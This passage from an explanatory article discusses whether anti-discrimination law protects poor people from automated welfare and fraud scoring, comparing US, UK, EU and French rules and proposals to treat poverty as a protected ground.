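The change leaves few people able to bring a case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement already depended on the government. Migrants in the imaginary city could claim intentional discrimination only if officials had chosen the language feature in order to target them, and nobody did. An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into employment law, and some states have their own rules. People can also still bring constitutional due process claims, which succeeded against Idaho's formula but failed for Eric Loomis.

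### Poverty as a legal ground

Many features in welfare and child-protection scores measure poverty or the use of services poor people depend on. In most places, the law does not forbid disadvantaging someone for being poor. Britain's Equality Act does not list poverty as a protected characteristic, and the US Supreme Court declined in 1973 to give poor people the constitutional protection it gives racial minorities. A paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026) raises the same problem in EU countries and notes that governments may aim automated fraud detection at people in poverty instead of at wealthy people who avoid taxes.

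A poor person can sometimes rely on another ground, such as minority status. Suppose a score flags everyone on a low income in a city where 40% of the 200 minority claimants and 20% of the 800 majority claimants have low incomes. The minority claimants can show that the score flags them at twice the majority's rate. But 160 of the 240 people flagged belong to the majority and cannot make that argument, although the score treats them the same way. They would benefit only if someone else's case overturned the whole rule.

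*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) distinguishes closed lists of protected traits from open ones that let courts add more. The European Convention's list includes "property" and "other status", which gives poor claimants a basis for a claim. An open list can also cover groups that only a computer would have picked out. Dutch insurers, for instance, charged some drivers more because their flat number included a letter. However, an open list means an agency cannot know in advance which distinctions a court will reject.

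French law already lists economic vulnerability as a protected ground, so the challenge to CNAF's formula can directly contest its treatment of low earners. Britain's approach is weaker. Section 1 of the Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce socio-economic inequality. Scotland and Wales have brought this duty into force, but it gives individuals no right to compensation.

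A complete ban on distinctions by income would make means-tested benefits illegal, so any new protection needs exceptions, and Hacker and Zuiderveen Borgesius include some in their proposal. One workable rule, based on La Quadrature du Net's objection in France, would let an agency use income to calculate what a family is owed but require it to justify using low income as a reason to investigate them. CNAF would reply that errors are concentrated among low-income families. A court would then have to decide how much extra scrutiny poor families should bear because the benefits they depend on have complicated rules.
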